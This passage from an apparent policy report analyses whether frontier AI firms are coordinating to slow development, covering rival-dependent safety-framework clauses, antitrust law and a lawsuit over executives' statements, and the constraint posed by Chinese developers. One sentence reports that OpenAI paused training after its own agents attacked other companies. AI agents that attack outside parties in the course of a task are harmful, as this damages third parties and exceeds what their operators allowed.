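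Some of their other conduct looked more cautious. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He also called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting them, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei wrote in his November essay that evaluators had started work at Anthropic. But Anthropic had filed to go public in October, soon after OpenAI put off doing so.

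Most of this is compatible with either theory. The table sorts the kinds of conduct by what they would show.

| Conduct | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Keeping a training run on hold for as long as rivals do the same | Restraint |
| Moving computing power from capability to safety, with outside confirmation | Restraint |
| Waiting before using a new model to build the next one | Restraint |
| Moving staff or computing power from safety to capability | Racing |
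| Shortening safety tests because a rival is about to release a model | Racing |
| Releasing a new model | Either |
| Spending more on chips and data centers | Either |
| Filing for a stock-market listing, or postponing one | Either |
| Pausing after an accident | Either |

A model release is weak evidence of a firm's current pace because much of the work behind it took place months earlier. A firm that had halved its research effort in September could still have had a model ready for November. Spending is even harder to interpret. If a data center opens this autumn, the firm decided to build it a year or more ago, and it can use the same chips to train a stronger model, serve customers or study safety. A stock-market listing can also lead a firm to speed up or slow down.

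Pauses after accidents may have nothing to do with rivals, even though they seem like the best evidence for restraint. OpenAI stopped some training in the summer because its own agents had attacked other companies, and it would have had good reason to do so even if it had no rivals. Under tacit coordination, a firm would stay paused while its rivals did and resume when they resumed. Neither OpenAI's pause nor Anthropic's is known to have worked this way. OpenAI's also began before the September statements, so the statements can't have caused it.

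Anthropic's 14-day wait is the strongest candidate because it applies to pace, involves some sacrifice by the firm and began without any law requiring it. If OpenAI and Google adopted similar waits and then lengthened them together, that would closely fit the repeated-game account. If they instead used the two weeks to catch up and Anthropic then dropped its rule, the contest account would fit better.

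### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Some firms had already written into their safety frameworks how they would respond to a careless rival. These policies set out which safeguards a firm will apply to dangerous models, and they include conditions about what other developers do.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the most explicit clause on responding to a rival's weaker safeguards. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

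Google DeepMind attached a similar condition to its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. It recommended some protective measures to the whole industry, because they do little good if only one firm takes them, and said its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others took similar steps.

Anthropic used to promise to stop training if it could not make a model safe enough. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, replaced that with a promise to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Otherwise it would aim to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

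OpenAI's clause resembles a trigger strategy, since it permits less caution after a rival has been less careful, but it is a weak one because OpenAI only says that it may respond. In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report, the critical discount factor is 0.50 if a rival is certain to respond to a breach. It rises to 0.67 if there is only a 75% chance that the rival ever responds. At 50% it reaches 1, so even very patient firms would not hold back.

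OpenAI's clause reads more like permission to avoid being left behind than a threat, and OpenAI probably didn't mean it as one. A firm that wanted to deter its rivals would make its response automatic and painful, but OpenAI promises to stay safer than the firm that provoked it. The clause also requires OpenAI to confirm the change in risk. Careful checking makes a false alarm less likely to set off a general loosening of safeguards, but it gives the careless rival more time to profit.

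Anthropic's version is closer to the pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, but under that strategy tied firms also pace together, while Anthropic's promise applies only when it leads. If two firms with such a policy were tied, each could decide that it wasn't ahead and keep going. This is a practical problem when rankings disagree about whether Anthropic or OpenAI has the best model.

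All of these clauses concern safeguards more than speed. Their triggers rely on events that outsiders can see, such as the release of a model, so a firm that races in private wouldn't activate them.

### When parallel restraint becomes an illegal agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a violation requires an agreement. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), the Supreme Court held that firms don't break the law just by behaving alike. If three AI firms each slow down because each expects the others to do the same, they don't violate Section 1, even if customers wait longer for better models.

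The trigger strategies of repeated-game theory work the same way whether firms reached them by talking or by watching one another, but a court considers how the firms reached them. This difference matters for AI because experiments on communication suggest that three or four firms usually need to talk to coordinate, and talking can turn lawful restraint into an illegal agreement.

A court can find that the firms made an agreement even if they signed nothing. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on later showings of their films. The distributors largely complied. There was no proof that they had discussed it with each other, but the Supreme Court inferred an agreement because each knew that the others had received the same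 proposal and that the plan would work only if all of them took part.

Public statements can also serve as evidence of an agreement. In 2015 passengers sued the four largest US airlines, alleging that they had agreed to limit seats to keep fares high, and pointed to executives' public remarks about "capacity discipline". The judge let the case proceed the next year. Southwest later settled for $15 million and American for $45 million, both without admitting wrongdoing. The case resembles AI pacing more closely than a price cartel would, because the airlines allegedly agreed to grow more slowly.

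A firm can face legal action even if no rival accepts its proposal. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Valassis, which published coupon inserts for newspapers. Its chief executive had used a call with investors to describe the terms on which the company would end a price war with its only rival. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude and acted under a separate law that doesn't require an agreement.

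If a court does find an agreement, good intentions may not make it legal. A society of engineers banned its members from competing on price and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. AI firms that agreed to slow down would make a very similar argument. A shared technical standard, such as a common test for dangerous capabilities, would carry less legal risk, because courts recognize that standards can help customers and often weigh their benefits against their harms.

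Governments have also pursued firms for holding back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduced pollution, and the carmakers settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. In both cases, the delayed technology would have protected the public, whereas AI firms want to slow a technology that might endanger it. But European law prohibits agreements that limit "technical development" and has no general exception for dangerous technologies.

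Article 101 of the EU's main treaty reaches further than Section 1 because it also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. Purely parallel conduct is lawful under both. The treaty exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, as long as the restrictions are necessary and competition survives. Firms could argue that an agreement to make AI safer meets this test, but they would have to show that a less restrictive one wouldn't have worked.

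### The lawsuit over the September statements

Nine days after Amodei's essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on a suit claiming that the four firms had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming their paying customers.

The plaintiffs can point to a public proposal and three quick endorsements, which looks a little like the letter in *Interstate Circuit*. Amodei wrote that a common limit needed industry-wide coordination, so his rivals knew the plan depended on all of them. But a person can agree with an opinion without agreeing to act on it, and Altman's statement that "we need to pace the frontier" didn't commit OpenAI to any particular speed. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), federal courts have dismissed complaints that describe only parallel conduct and assert that it must result from an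 agreement.

Much of what the executives said may have legal protection. Under a doctrine named after two Supreme Court cases, *Noerr* and *Pennington*, rivals may jointly ask the government for rules that restrict competition. The July letter asked for government help, as did much of Amodei's plan. The doctrine would not cover a private agreement to slow down while the firms waited for the government to respond.

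The plaintiffs may find it hardest to show that anything slowed. In *Interstate Circuit*, the distributors complied with the letter. The AI firms kept releasing models through the autumn, which makes it difficult to argue that subscribers got less than they paid for. This evidence of racing helps the firms in court. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case with evidence that would convince an economist of restraint, such as several firms holding back training runs for the same period.

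Fear of antitrust suits can discourage restraint even if this one fails. Private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses, and the leading AI products have a great many customers. A cautious lawyer might tell a firm to say less about its pace, avoid asking rivals about theirs, and keep a written record of its own reasons for any delay. Keeping a record doesn't hurt tacit coordination, but the other two steps make it harder because rivals need to see a firm's restraint to respond to it.

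Embedded evaluators could raise a similar problem. If the same organization works inside several labs and tells each one whether the others have resumed training, a court might see it as the hub of an agreement among the labs. The firms could reduce this risk, and better serve the public, by having evaluators publish the information or report it to a government body.

### An exemption or supervised talks

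The firms disagree about how much the law prevents. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman welcomed a federal framework, but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Both can be right, because a firm can slow down, admit evaluators and publish what it is doing on its own, but needs legal protection to agree with its rivals on how fast they will all go.

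In October 2026, Hanley and Rao rejected the case for an antitrust exemption as a ruse and proposed supervised talks instead. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a broad exemption could protect more than safety work. Firms that discuss when each will train and release its next model also learn when each will have something new to sell, which could help them keep prices up. Fewer releases would also leave customers with older products for longer. Supervision would let an official stop such discussions and keep a record of what the firms said.

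But supervision alone doesn't make an agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their efforts to raise prices. The Supreme Court held that this didn't protect them, because Congress had not authorized the scheme. Similarly, the president's approval may not protect the firms that signed the White House accord if they make a private deal on speed. The September 4 letter from state lawmakers wouldn't protect such a deal either, because states can shield private agreements only through a clear policy that they actively supervise.

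American law already offers some intermediate options. The Justice Department will tell firms in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, though its answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs. The Defense Production Act has let the government go further and bring competitors together to make voluntary agreements. Officials oversee the talks, and participants gain a defense against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical equipment suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. The Act would fit a slowdown poorly because Congress wrote it to increase supplies, but it shows that the government can combine supervised talks with legal protection.

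*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for frontier developers, describes a process that such talks could adopt. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses, the others learn of the failure and pause related work, and everyone resumes once they have adequate precautions. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought labs should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

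The legal risk depends on why the other developers pause. If a firm publishes a worrying test result and each rival decides on its own to stop, the rivals are responding to public information. If they promised in advance to stop, a court might strike down their agreement. If a law requires all of them to stop, they don't need an agreement. Antitrust law makes the most effective version, the advance promise, legally risky. But it also keeps AI firms from forming an ordinary cartel, so a narrow rule for safety pauses would be less dangerous than a general exemption.

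If Congress authorized a pacing agreement and exempted it from antitrust law, firms could join without fear of antitrust lawsuits and include penalties that a court would enforce. Restraint would then no longer depend on rivals punishing a breach themselves.

Legislation would avoid the antitrust problem, which is an advantage of Amodei's November plan over the second step of his September one. But when the firms ask for a law, critics such as Sacks accuse them of seeking protection from competition. The firms can avoid both this accusation and the risk of antitrust suits only by slowing down separately, which is the form of restraint that depends most on trust.

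### Developers who would not slow down

Even a legal agreement between American firms would not bind anyone else. Sacks and other prominent figures in Silicon Valley objected in September that a slowdown would just let adversaries catch up, and Berkowitz reported that nobody in China seemed to be reconsidering in a similar way. Amodei partly agreed, writing that firms in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because otherwise those projects would pull ahead.

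That limit is tight, because Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months. If American firms went at half speed while Chinese firms stayed at full speed, the gap would close in 14 months. The American firms would make seven months' worth of progress in that time, so they would gain seven months for safety work. Going at three-quarters speed would close the gap in 28 months and gain the same seven. The firms can't gain more time than the lead they started with, however they spread the slowdown.

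Amodei hoped that slowing down would provide "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels. By his own rule, a seven-month lead isn't enough for that. A 14-month lead, the longest Epoch AI found, would allow only a little over a year. Reaching two years would require a longer lead or some slowing in China too.

The American lead could be longer than it looks. Followers can copy methods the leaders have proved and may learn from the leaders' released models. Both advantages shrink as a follower gets closer, so a Chinese firm might progress more slowly as it approached the frontier. A shortage of advanced chips would also slow its progress. Amodei wants to keep American export controls for this reason. According to Parekh, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has opposed him all year on China and open-source AI. But chip controls could push China to build its own supply, which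 would make a later slowdown harder to enforce.

How much a trailing outsider matters during a slowdown depends on which firms create the risk. If only the most capable firm does, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, a slowdown by the leaders makes everyone safer until another firm catches up with them. If any lab can create risk, as in Gan's model, an outsider that keeps racing adds to it from the start. So does a careless developer of open-weight models, which an agreement between four closed labs would not affect. Slowing the leaders still removes their part of the risk.

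Another reply is that China might accept something less than a full slowdown. Amodei suggested several levels of agreement. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons. A harder one would have both sides test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI improves itself. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other, and argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage.

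The comparison is weaker where progress is hard to observe. Satellites could count missile silos, but a firm can train a model in an ordinary-looking data center, and even a small secret lead might grow if AI does the research. By November the United States and China had taken a more modest step, welcomed by Amodei, toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can keep a false alarm from starting a race, but it doesn't give either country a way to check how fast the other is progressing.

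Competition from China also affects restraint among American firms. If they expect a Chinese developer to catch up and race no matter what they do, they face something like a deadline, and each has less to lose by breaking restraint early. They would have more rounds in which to respond to one another if they all believed their lead would last.
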